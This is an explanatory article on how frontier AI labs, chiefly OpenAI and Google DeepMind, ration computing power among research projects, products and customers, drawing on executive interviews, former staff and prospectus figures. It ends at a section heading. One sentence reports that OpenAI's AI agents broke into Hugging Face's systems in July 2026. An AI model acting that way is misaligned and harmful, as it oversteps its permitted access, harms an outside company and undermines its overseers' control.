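# How frontier AI labs ration computing power among their researchers: what insiders say

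## What is being rationed inside an AI lab, and who describes it?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent firms, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to larger ones, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. All of them need computing power, or compute, to build and run their models. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Researchers at these labs want to try more ideas than the machines can run, so somebody has to decide whose work goes ahead. Outsiders know about those decisions mostly from people who made them or lost out in them.

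### Chips and the jobs that occupy them

The physical stock consists of chips, mostly GPUs, which carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. Most GPUs come from Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million, Anthropic's at 1.2 million, Meta's lab at 1 million and SpaceX's at 0.6 million. The error bars are wide (DeepMind's run from 1 million to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain.

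Managers hand out time on the chips, measured in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, and an H100-hour costs about $2 to rent. Researchers request a number of chips for a number of days, and the decision about who gets them is called the allocation.

Experiments, final training runs and serving all draw on the same supply of computing power. An experiment tests whether an idea works and is usually much smaller than the training of a released model. The final training run is the large one that produces a model meant for release. It begins with a long pass over text and ends with post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model for users and customers.

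A chip working on one of these jobs holds the job's model in its memory and does its calculations. Engineers can split a chip between two jobs or let them take turns, but the jobs then share the same total capacity. Chips are even harder to share during a large training run, because thousands of them work in step and continually exchange results. Taking away a few hundred, even for an afternoon, would disrupt the run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's inputs, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the low end of both ranges, the run would have taken up about 86 million chip-hours that no other project could use.

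Once a job ends, though, its chips can usually go to something quite different. Anthropic describes its compute in its prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The research and product sides of a lab compete for chips because the same chips can be used for research and for serving customers.

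### How the compute divides

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a podcast interview that "more compute goes into that endeavor of doing exploration" than into training the finished model (Core Memory, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, 1 December 2025). Chen and the company's chief scientist regularly rank its research projects. His account differs from the popular picture, in which compute is divided between training and serving customers. He gave no figure, and he was making a case for OpenAI as a lab that looks for the next paradigm while others copy results and chase benchmarks. The interview had opened with Meta's attempts to hire his staff.

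His remark can be compared with an outside estimate, though only for 2024. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on rented compute from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" of its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows where it draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

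The next step was to estimate the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The estimate for GPT-4.5 used the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the going rate per chip-hour. The estimates for the other models, including GPT-4o and the early reasoning models, started from an estimated number of arithmetic operations, which was converted into chip-hours and then dollars. The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total, about a tenth of R&D compute. Of the whole $6.8 billion, about 7% went to final runs, a little over a quarter to serving models, and about two thirds to everything else.

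The estimate relies on documents that went to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year is a projection, and the two-year assumption is a guess. Neither problem changes the ordering. Without the doubling, R&D compute falls to $4 billion and the final runs rise to about 12% of it. The final runs would have to have cost five times as much as estimated to reach half of the $5 billion. The main weakness is that the remainder includes more than experiments. It also covers generating synthetic data (training text that models write) and training models that were never released. Some of that is exploration in Chen's sense and some is production work, and the estimate cannot separate the two, so it fits his statement without quite confirming it.

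MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied much the same method and found that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models and drops to 12.2% without it. The two companies trail the frontier, and they spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute in the periods studied, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. Z.ai apparently still does much of the exploration that a follower would be expected to skip. Spending a large share of compute on exploration therefore looks like an ordinary part of building models, and Chen's use of it to set OpenAI apart is unconvincing.

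All these percentages are shares of spending. Experiments fail, wait in queues and need debugging, while engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy. Exploration could therefore account for a smaller share of the computation actually performed than of spending, as Denain and Wu point out. Spending is the better guide to rationing, since a chip assigned to one experiment is unavailable to everyone else even when it is idle.

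Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and serving. This is consistent with two other figures for that year. An Epoch AI analysis of GPT-5 cites projected R&D compute of about $9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports of a $16 billion total cloud bill. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that R&D accounted for $4.1 billion and inference for $2.7 billion.

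The newest numbers come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The totals carry more weight than a remark in an interview because a company that misstates its accounts in a prospectus risks lawsuits, though a prospectus is also a sales document. Tom's Hardware estimated the parts of the breakdown that the filing leaves out.

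| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion, of which final runs about $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, including internal use of Claude | $2.38 billion, plus at most $0.64 billion for free access | Tom's Hardware |

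OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have moved in opposite directions. Serving grew from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute to about half within a year. At Anthropic, paid serving fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, even as revenue grew fourteenfold. These figures aren't enough to infer a research strategy, because Anthropic's R&D figure also includes the compute its employees use when they run its AI model, Claude, for their daily work.

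None of the newer figures separates experiments from final runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI still cited its estimate for 2024. The claim that a leading lab uses more compute for exploration than for final runs therefore rests on that estimate and on Chen's statement about 2025. Better data may come, because in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to track, and the company released a first snapshot. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), safety work took 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. This figure covers only one week and uses the company's own definition of safety work.

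### Why money does not end the shortage

AI labs ration computing power despite spending heavily on it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Chen put its research staff at about 500. If half of the year-end capacity went to R&D, that averaged about 1,700 H100s per researcher, though the average doesn't show what any one person receives. Yet in Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said in April 2026 that the company had lived with scarcity for years and that its most intense internal conversations were about allocation.

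Part of the explanation is that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips its researchers share today reflect a forecast made more than a year ago. Some of its orders are for much later. Tom's Hardware lists a first delivery of AMD chips in 2027 and more TPUs between 2028 and 2031. Installing the chips after delivery takes more time. Sellers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. New data centres also need grid connections and sometimes new power stations, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

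A lab could in principle order far more computing power than it expects to need, but if it must pay for capacity it doesn't use, over-ordering can bankrupt it. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic must book much of its capacity before it knows what customers will use. Estimates of what the company may spend under its plans and contracts range from up to $567 billion (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to roughly $800 billion (Tom's Hardware); the filing leaves the total blank. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential draft, reported that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending was either non-cancellable or due whether or not it used the capacity.

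A lab also can't easily rent more computing power at short notice, because its rivals are trying to do the same. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Anthropic rented an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. In October, RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were supplying Anthropic with too little capacity because they too had come to see it as a competitor.

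Researchers also compete with customers for compute. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that customer demand consistently exceeds the compute it has, which means that nearly any chip a researcher uses could be earning revenue. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, reportedly said in an interview that the company won't go below a minimum amount of compute for model development, even if that makes serving customers harder. The wording comes from Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a machine-made summary, so it deserves some caution. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of the same conversation, reports that Rao spends 30 to 40% of his time on compute. If the report of a minimum is right, research at Anthropic has a guaranteed share of compute, which the researchers still have to divide among themselves.

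### Who is talking

Executives who speak on the record, such as Brockman and Rao, know how much compute their lab has and how it is split between research and customers. They also benefit when investors and suppliers believe that no amount of compute is enough. Brockman, for example, made his remark just after his interviewer asked about Anthropic's insinuation that OpenAI was spending recklessly on compute, and claiming scarcity was the natural defence.

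Research heads know the individual decisions because they make them. By talking about them, they stand to gain recruits and a reputation for choosing well. Chen, the main example, is better placed than anyone to say what OpenAI funds, but he has little reason to dwell on the good projects he turned down.

Former staff who have founded companies can describe what it was like to ask for chips and be refused, but only for the period before they left. Their new firms also benefit from the story that a big lab denied a promising idea the computing power it needed. The story may still be true. People do leave over such refusals, and current employees are unlikely to discuss them in public.

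Readers cannot tell whether an anonymous source in the press has firsthand knowledge, and the source may be motivated by a grievance, a negotiation or a wish to correct the official version. Documents are better evidence. OpenAI's 2024 spending figures come from documents that journalists saw, and they fit what else is known of its revenue and losses. The leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus is stronger evidence still, because the half-year revenue of $16.3 billion and net loss of $80.7 billion that RTTNews repeated from it match the public filing.

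Anonymous interviewees in studies are mostly working researchers. They know their own queues and failed runs firsthand and gain little from an unnamed quotation, although many hold shares in the company. They rarely see how the lab divides its whole computing budget. The lab may also control interviewers' access to them and what the interviewers can publish. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released a study of the pace of development at Anthropic that drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic had invited METR to do the study, and Anthropic redacted a good deal of the result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He justified them by citing commercial secrecy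 and the worry that the details would show other labs how to go faster.

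## How does OpenAI decide which research projects get GPUs?

OpenAI divides its chips from the top down. Senior executives decide how much computing power goes to research and how much to products. Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki then divide the research share among projects. The managers under them get some capacity to hand out as they see fit, and a small team finds the actual machines. Most of this comes from interviews given between autumn 2025 and September 2026 by Chen, Pachocki and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who all grant chips and don't have to ask for them.

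### The split between research and products

In autumn 2025 Brockman said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who then led the product side, set the split between research and products. Simo has since left the role because of a chronic illness, according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*. CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není* reported in 2026 that Brockman had taken charge of both the product side and the computing infrastructure, which together have nearly 1,500 employees. It isn't clear who took over Simo's part in the decision, but Brockman looks like the obvious candidate because he now runs both.

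He plays down his role. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) covers a Bloomberg podcast from September in which he called allocation the hardest problem at OpenAI and said he does as little of it as he can. He said Chen or Pachocki decide where research compute goes, and he compared the task to allocating capital. Exame published his remarks in Portuguese, so the exact words are uncertain. The remarks leave open who decides how much compute goes to research overall.

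Brockman has said more about how OpenAI ranks its products. In spring 2026, Kantrowitz asked him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* why the company was shutting down video generation. Brockman described a "stack rank", a single ordered list of priorities, with a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out hard tasks for its user at the top. He said OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute for even those two, so everything below them was in trouble. In September, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company was so short of compute that it had to make cuts, and that it had cancelled Sora, its video generator, even though he considered the technology amazing.

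Sora is a useful case because outsiders know the product that lost out on chips, whereas they would rarely recognise the name of a research project that was refused them. Still, a chip shortage is a less embarrassing reason to give for closing a famous product than weak demand, and Brockman didn't say how many chips Sora had used or which projects received them afterwards.

### How Chen and Pachocki divide the research share

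The fullest recent description is in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen's June interview with the podcast Latent Space. The interviewer had heard that OpenAI goes through about 300 research projects every one to two months, and Chen did not dispute it. For a research staff of about 500, that is fewer than two people per project, so either many projects are small or the same people work on several.

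Chen thinks dividing up compute in these rounds forces the leadership to ask whether chips and people are assigned to the most important work. He said the broad research roadmap should stay stable because people need something to rely on, but the order of the work and the resources for each part can change.

Chen named three main areas of research: pre-training (the first long pass over text), reinforcement learning, and a third that combines post-training with alignment (making models behave as intended). He wants "three to five bets" from each organisation, tied into the main roadmap. If by organisations he meant these three areas, that makes nine to fifteen bets across research. Leadership gives large blocks of compute directly to these bets. Managers also receive flexible pools of compute, which they can use to support projects they believe in or to adjust leadership's allocations. Chen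 said he doesn't like to micromanage his managers.

OpenAI can have both nine to fifteen bets and 300 projects only if most of the projects are either part of a bet or run on compute from the flexible pools. Chen did not say how large the pools are. Managers could run pilot studies with 5% of research compute, while 40% would let them run a second research programme alongside the official one.

Pachocki said on 9 April 2026 on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint, that OpenAI had started to set aside a large part of its compute for the most scalable methods, meaning those he expects to keep improving as they get more computing power (CEOInterviews.AI, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, 2026; rough transcript in Chiang, *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*). He conceded that this isn't always the most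 efficient use of the chips, since a little of that compute could speed up many other things. But he worried that the company would otherwise divide all its compute among interesting projects and never get to the ones it considered most important.

The reasoning holds if large experiments need a minimum number of chips to be useful. Suppose a test needs 10,000 chips to show anything, and a hundred other projects could each make good use of 100. Giving 100 chips to any one of the small projects looks like a better use of them than keeping them for the big test. A manager who approves the small requests one at a time makes a sensible decision each time but has no chips left for the big test. Reserving the 10,000 chips beforehand prevents this, but it means turning down some projects that would have produced results sooner.

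Pachocki also listed what he looks for when he sets priorities. The experimental evidence and the evaluations have to be sound. He then asks whether the researchers understand why a method works, whether they expect it to hold up at larger scale, and whether later work can build on it. He rates a one-off improvement lower, even if the measured gain is real.

Chiang wrote in a summary of the interview that the reserved compute goes to OpenAI's "core product line", but the transcript doesn't support that. Pachocki was talking about methods that raise a model's general intelligence, and a little later he said that research priorities had increasingly diverged from short-term product strategy. As an example, he said that OpenAI's coding tools had been secondary on the product side for some time, which indicated little about what his researchers were working on.

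### One project's path through the system

For example, suppose a researcher suspects that models would get better at week-long tasks if training rewarded partial progress as well as the finished result. The numbers that follow are made up, except for the rental price of about $2 per chip-hour.

She starts by asking her manager for 64 GPUs for a week, which is about 10,750 chip-hours, or roughly $21,500. The manager likes the idea and allocates the GPUs from the flexible pool, so the request doesn't have to go to Chen or Pachocki. The company has hundreds of thousands of chips, so using 64 barely affects anyone else.

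The researcher's small test goes well, but many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. To find out whether hers works on a large model, she needs 2,000 GPUs for three weeks, or about a million GPU-hours, at a cost of about $2 million. That is more than her manager can spare, so her project goes into the next review, where it competes with about 300 others.

Chen and Pachocki have probably never looked at her code. They see a result, a request and a manager who vouches for both, and Pachocki's questions matter at this stage. If the gain shows up on only one kind of coding task, her idea looks like a one-off and drops down the list. If it shows up on several kinds and she can explain why, her manager can present it as part of the bet on reinforcement learning, which already has a large block of compute. Adding a project to an existing bet is probably easier than starting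 a new one, because there are few bets and the leadership has already committed to them.

If a researcher's request is denied, she can wait a month or two for the next round or shrink the experiment until the flexible pool can cover it. Somebody at another lab may publish the idea while she waits, and a smaller experiment may be too small to settle the question.

After OpenAI approves a project that needs, say, 2,000 GPUs, somebody still has to find them. Brockman said in autumn 2025 that a small team does this by looking for projects that are winding down and moving their GPUs to the new one. The GPUs also have to work in step, so 2,000 scattered over several sites would be of little use. A researcher may therefore get approval well before she gets the GPUs.

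A high rank doesn't fully protect a researcher's run. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman said afterwards, according to Exame, that OpenAI had slowed several runs and painfully overhauled many of its processes. Decisions like this override the ranking, and the researcher has no say in them.

When the three weeks are over, the chips go back to the team that allocates them. Because a project loses its GPUs when it ends, the researcher has a motive to keep describing hers as nearly finished. The regular review is the obvious check on that. If the idea failed at the larger scale, she writes up what went wrong. Chen said that such write-ups have value even when an idea doesn't work. They may be the only information a later team has when someone proposes the same thing again.

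### What has changed since 2023

According to press reports, teams in 2023 and 2024 instead received a compute budget each quarter, and a team that needed more before the next round asked for what OpenAI called flex compute. Those reports exist largely because the Superalignment team, a safety group that OpenAI has since dissolved, complained that the company kept refusing its requests.

In the 2026 accounts, OpenAI's leaders review projects more often than under that routine and choose the big ones more firmly. Chen said that OpenAI was trying to do "a little bit more directive compute allocation", and Pachocki described the reserved block as a discipline the company had started to keep. Control of spare capacity may also have moved to managers. Teams had to request flex compute, whereas a manager with a flexible pool can use it without anyone's permission. If so, OpenAI has tightened its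 control over large projects while giving managers more freedom with small ones.

A review every month or two doesn't rule out quarterly budgets, because the leadership could rank projects more often than it resets the totals. The older reports also draw on people whose requests had failed, while the newer description comes from the man who approves requests. They could be describing the same system, even if those people saw repeated refusals and he saw empowered managers.

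Reviewing more often at least makes practical sense. OpenAI's computing power grew seventeenfold over 2024 and 2025, which is more than 40% per quarter if the growth was steady, so a quarterly budget would have been badly out of date by the time it expired. This growth also makes the process somewhat less contentious, since Chen and Pachocki can give new chips to one project without taking old ones from another.

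OpenAI's process for allocating GPUs hasn't ended the arguments over them. Brockman told Kim that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have. A refusal therefore slows the researcher as well as the project, and managers at OpenAI judge researchers by results. Chen said that it usually takes six months to a year to see which new researchers will make the most impact. Someone who spends two of those months waiting for GPUs has less to show, and only a careful manager would correct for that.

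Pachocki said research leaders normally try not to worry much about the quality of the current model, because the more valuable ideas take longer. But OpenAI's researchers now do most of their coding with the company's own models, and he expects the models to drive much of the research itself. A better model this spring would then speed up all the work that follows. That strengthens the case for giving short-term improvements the chips he wants to reserve for long-term research. He said he and Chen spend a lot of time on this tension, but he didn't offer a formula for resolving it.

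### Does ranking from the top pick the right research?

The best argument for central ranking is that some experiments are so large that somebody has to be able to take chips from many people and give them to a few. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, was its first trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. If half of the company's capacity at the end of 2025 went to research and development, an equal division among 300 projects would have given each the equivalent of about 2,800 H100s, too few to train Astra or run the larger experiments that come before such a model.

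Chen's favourite example is reasoning, in which models learn to think through a problem at length before answering. Before o1, its first released reasoning model, OpenAI already had a recipe that worked, and Chen recalled that people naturally asked why they should spend effort on something else. A vote among project leaders might well have stopped the project. Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, with the conviction that got it started, and said that it still took a lot of steering to bring the whole company behind it.

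This is decent evidence that leaders with conviction can rescue an unpopular idea. It is weaker evidence for the ranking system as a whole, because Chen picked the example after it had succeeded and didn't mention any directives from above that wasted a year of compute. Sutskever and Pachocki were also already among the most respected researchers in the company, and a newcomer with the same idea would have had a much harder time.

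Limited attention is a more basic difficulty. If Chen and Pachocki gave each of 300 projects ten minutes, one review would take them 50 hours, and they would have to repeat it a month or two later while also running a research organisation. In practice they must rely on summaries from managers, so the quality of a summary affects a project's ranking. Chen more or less accepts this, and counts the ability to convince colleagues that an idea is promising among the things that set good researchers apart. This is partly reasonable, because a person who can't explain why a method should work may not understand it. But persuasive people can also be wrong, and the system Chen describes has no obvious way to detect this before their projects have used the GPUs.

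Chen said that experienced managers also get a sense of a researcher by checking whether the person's intuitions match their own. He was talking about spotting talent, not ranking projects, but the same managers present the projects. By his account, they were often the best researchers of the previous period. A group selected this way should be very good at extending what has worked, but may be slow to see the value of ideas that contradict its experience.

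Chen would reply that anyone can overturn the leadership's view with hard evidence. He said that several core parts of the roadmap began with a researcher whom nobody was directing. But gathering evidence in this field takes compute, so the people who assign the chips also influence who gets to prove them wrong. The flexible pools matter so much because they let a manager provide compute for the first test of an idea that the leadership doesn't believe in. An internal market, which Google has used, is another way to bring in knowledge that the leadership lacks.

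OpenAI's record on products gives some idea of the damage a wrong ranking can do. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether ChatGPT's success had distracted the company, used up a lot of GPUs and made it late in serving businesses. Brockman conceded some truth in the charge that OpenAI had been late to AI agents, but defended the billion users as an investment. Pachocki attributes the mistake, if it was one, to product decisions and not to the ranking of research projects. He may be right, but he helps make that ranking, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it.

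A fair test of OpenAI's choices would compare projects that were narrowly approved with projects that were narrowly rejected, and check a year later how many of the rejected ideas had worked elsewhere. OpenAI could do this with its own records, but outsiders can only look at cases where people left to pursue an idea somewhere else. Pachocki's interviewer brought up one such case. Several new companies had formed around continual learning, the attempt to build models that keep learning after their training ends, and some of the people working on it had come from OpenAI. Pachocki said the movement confused him a little. In his view, OpenAI had been working towards continual learning all along, because its models learn from whatever a user gives them and more training makes them better at it. On that view, the idea already has compute. The people who left evidently thought a different approach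 deserved some too, and neither side can show that it is right until somebody gives that approach enough chips for a serious attempt.

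## How does Google divide its chips among research, products and customers?

Researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs until 2023, used to bid against each other for chips. Now senior managers decide who gets them. Gemini, the company's main AI model, comes first, and other research gets what remains. Research also competes with Google's own products and its cloud customers for the same chips, according to Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington.

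Etzioni was talking to Bloomberg, whose May 2026 report is the main source on the subject. The Los Angeles Times ran it as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, and The Star ran it as *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. Bloomberg quoted four former Google researchers by name: Andrew Dai, Anna Goldie, Ioannis Antonoglou and Tom McGrath. The first three have founded AI companies and McGrath is chief scientist at one, so all four have a stake in such stories, as people at start-ups usually do. Bloomberg also cited current employees without naming them.

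### The credit market at Google Brain

Dai and Goldie told Bloomberg that each researcher at Brain received credits and spent them on chips, at a price that moved with demand. David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and then helped lead Brain, calls the system the Brain Credit Marketplace in *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a March 2024 Latent Space interview. These three people left for three different companies and describe the same mechanism, so there is little reason to doubt that it existed. None of them gave prices or budgets.

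In a hypothetical market of this kind, ten researchers share 1,000 chips, and each gets 100 credits a week, which expire if unspent. In a normal week, each researcher spends 50 credits. Together they spend 500 credits on 1,000 chips, so a chip costs half a credit for the week and each researcher gets 100 chips.

Then one of the ten decides to train a much larger model. She persuades her nine colleagues to give her the 50 credits that each would have left unused, and adds them to all 100 of her own. She bids 550 credits and they still bid 50 each, so the total rises to 1,000 and the price doubles to one credit per chip. She gets 550 chips, and each colleague gets 50, half as many as the week before.

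Her colleagues gave away credits they thought they didn't need and lost half their experiments as a result, yet she still has only a little over half the chips. If her run needs 900 chips, she must control 900 of the 1,000 credits, so eight of her nine colleagues have to give her all their credits and stop their own work until the run ends. Luan remembers much the same problem on a larger scale. He said that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work.

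Smaller alliances were easier. Goldie said that some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, which she remembers fondly as a way to "bond together and make something happen". In the example, when some credits go unused, everybody else's credits buy more chips and none sit idle, so a team that spends a sleeping colleague's credits mostly takes chips from other teams. Pooling increases total research only when the chips would otherwise have been idle, as may have happened at night. But it did let a few people who trusted each other run an experiment that none of them had enough credits to run alone.

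Brain hadn't always needed a market to divide its processors. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, joined the lab in its early years, when it fitted into a 30-person office. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript of a conversation from May 2026, he recalls his team telling Jeff Dean, the veteran engineer who helped build Brain, that they had run out of processors. Dean doubled their capacity by changing a number on an internal website. Dean says this stopped because exponential growth eventually catches up with you.

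At DeepMind, Google's London lab, the arrangements were looser still. Damion Yates, who joined about ten years ago and runs its reliability engineering, said in 2026 on The Prodcast, a Google podcast for engineers, that the lab had brought him in to raise its chip quota whenever it ran out. Until then, a researcher who got an error because no chips were free would tell the other hundred or so people that the data centre was full and they should all use another. For a while his team also allocated resources, because the lab had no compute planning team. Bloomberg describes the old DeepMind as more top-down than Brain, but if so, that must have applied more to its research goals than to its chips.

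### One model instead of several

By the early 2020s both labs were trying to build large general-purpose models. Dean helped steer two of them, PaLM and PaLM 2, while Vinyals led similar efforts at DeepMind. Dean said in The Transcript Desk's transcript that he decided it was silly to split the company's people and compute this way, and wrote a half-page memo saying so. Google merged the labs into Google DeepMind in 2023, and the joint model became Gemini. The name, which means twins, refers to the two teams.

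His argument depends on a difference between large models and small experiments. A company can use all the findings when ten teams run ten small experiments. But if two teams each train a large model on half the chips, both models will be weaker than the one the company could have trained with all of them, and most users will want only the better of the two. Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's leads, made the same point about staff, saying that one unified team is much better than five small ones.

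Neither man mentioned one advantage of rival teams, which is that if one bets on a bad design, the other may not. This protection matters less the surer the company is of its approach, and Dean said he was certain that coming together was right, though he was speaking as a leader of the project that got the chips. When the interviewer asked how controversial the merger had been, Dean talked about an uncontroversial difficulty, the eight-hour time difference between London and California.

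Dai told Bloomberg that the merged lab still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that the pool shrinks when the company is training a large model. A pool made up of leftover chips can shrink quickly. For example, if a lab has 100,000 chips and its main model uses 80,000, individual researchers share the other 20,000. If the next version of the model needs 90,000, the pool halves even though the main model's use has grown by only an eighth. Buying more chips doesn't enlarge the pool if the main model takes all the new ones.

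Google gives large runs such high priority that they keep their chips even when they stall, according to Yates. When one chip in such a run fails, all the others wait. Other people could in theory use them in the meantime, but starting their jobs takes longer than repairing the big one, so Google generally holds the chips for up to an hour. The size of these runs is confidential, but if one used 50,000 chips, an hour's stall would waste 50,000 chip-hours, more than enough for four experiments that each use 64 chips for a week. Holding the chips still makes sense if the run usually recovers in a few minutes, though it may frustrate researchers whose experiments are in the queue.

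The lab as a whole also competes for TPUs with the rest of Google, including the search and cloud units, and some of the cloud unit's customers are rival AI labs. Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia's Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business* describes a data centre near Niagara Falls whose developers will rent the power of thousands of Google's chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. Google is providing a $3.2 billion financial guarantee. Researchers told Bloomberg that they sometimes feel they are losing out to paying customers.

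### What former staff say it cost

In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor competing models could tell him. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better. According to Bloomberg, he discussed the idea with colleagues and quickly concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left and founded Elorian, which works on visual reasoning.

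By this account, Dai guessed that Google would refuse him the chips and didn't wait for an answer. He may have guessed correctly, since he knew the company well, but its managers may never have had to decide whether his project was worth the chips. A count of rejected requests would miss cases like his and so understate how much research the shortage prevents.

Dai is also the only source for the most concrete incident in the report. He said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work because of it. He didn't identify the run or say how many projects stopped, and Google's statement to Bloomberg doesn't mention the pause. His account is plausible, since projects that run on leftover chips would be expected to stop when a large training run needs them. The chips were still in use during those months,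 so the loss was the delay and whatever the researchers who gave up would have found. The pause may also have a longer-lasting effect, because researchers who have lost promised chips have good reason to choose projects they can finish before it happens again.

Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of compute when he worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. He later helped build Gemini, Google's favoured project, but felt that the company spent too little of its compute on post-training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and in 2024 they left to found ReflectionAI.

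OpenAI's reasoning models showed that they were right about the method. It is harder to judge whether Google was wrong. Antonoglou said only that it "wasn't clear" at the time that Google or DeepMind would take this path, and a lab that is behind has to get the first stage of training right before it can do much with the second. His case does show that working on the top priority isn't enough to get chips, because Gemini has internal divisions that can leave a researcher short of them.

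Some researchers at top labs work on language models although their real interests are elsewhere, according to Tom McGrath, a former Google researcher who now studies the inner workings of models at a start-up called Goodfire. He said that doing so brings them compute, promotion and a share in the glory of the big training run, and that "you won't have any accelerators [AI chips] if you don't". McGrath left Google in 2023, the year of the merger, and was speaking about leading labs in general, so his account isn't the best evidence of how Google works today.

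Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) is an essay by a researcher whom Google had laid off from Brain, where his team applied machine learning to smell. He drafted it in December 2022 and published it a week after Google announced the merger. Before the merged lab existed, he predicted that Google would move its researchers to language models, "first with the carrot, and then the stick", and McGrath and Dai describe something very similar.

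In the most recent account, Dai said that researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because leadership accepts such work more easily. If everyone with an unusual idea either leaves or presents it as an improvement to Gemini, leaders will see many proposals for improving Gemini and may wrongly conclude that their researchers share their priorities.

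### What Pichai puts first

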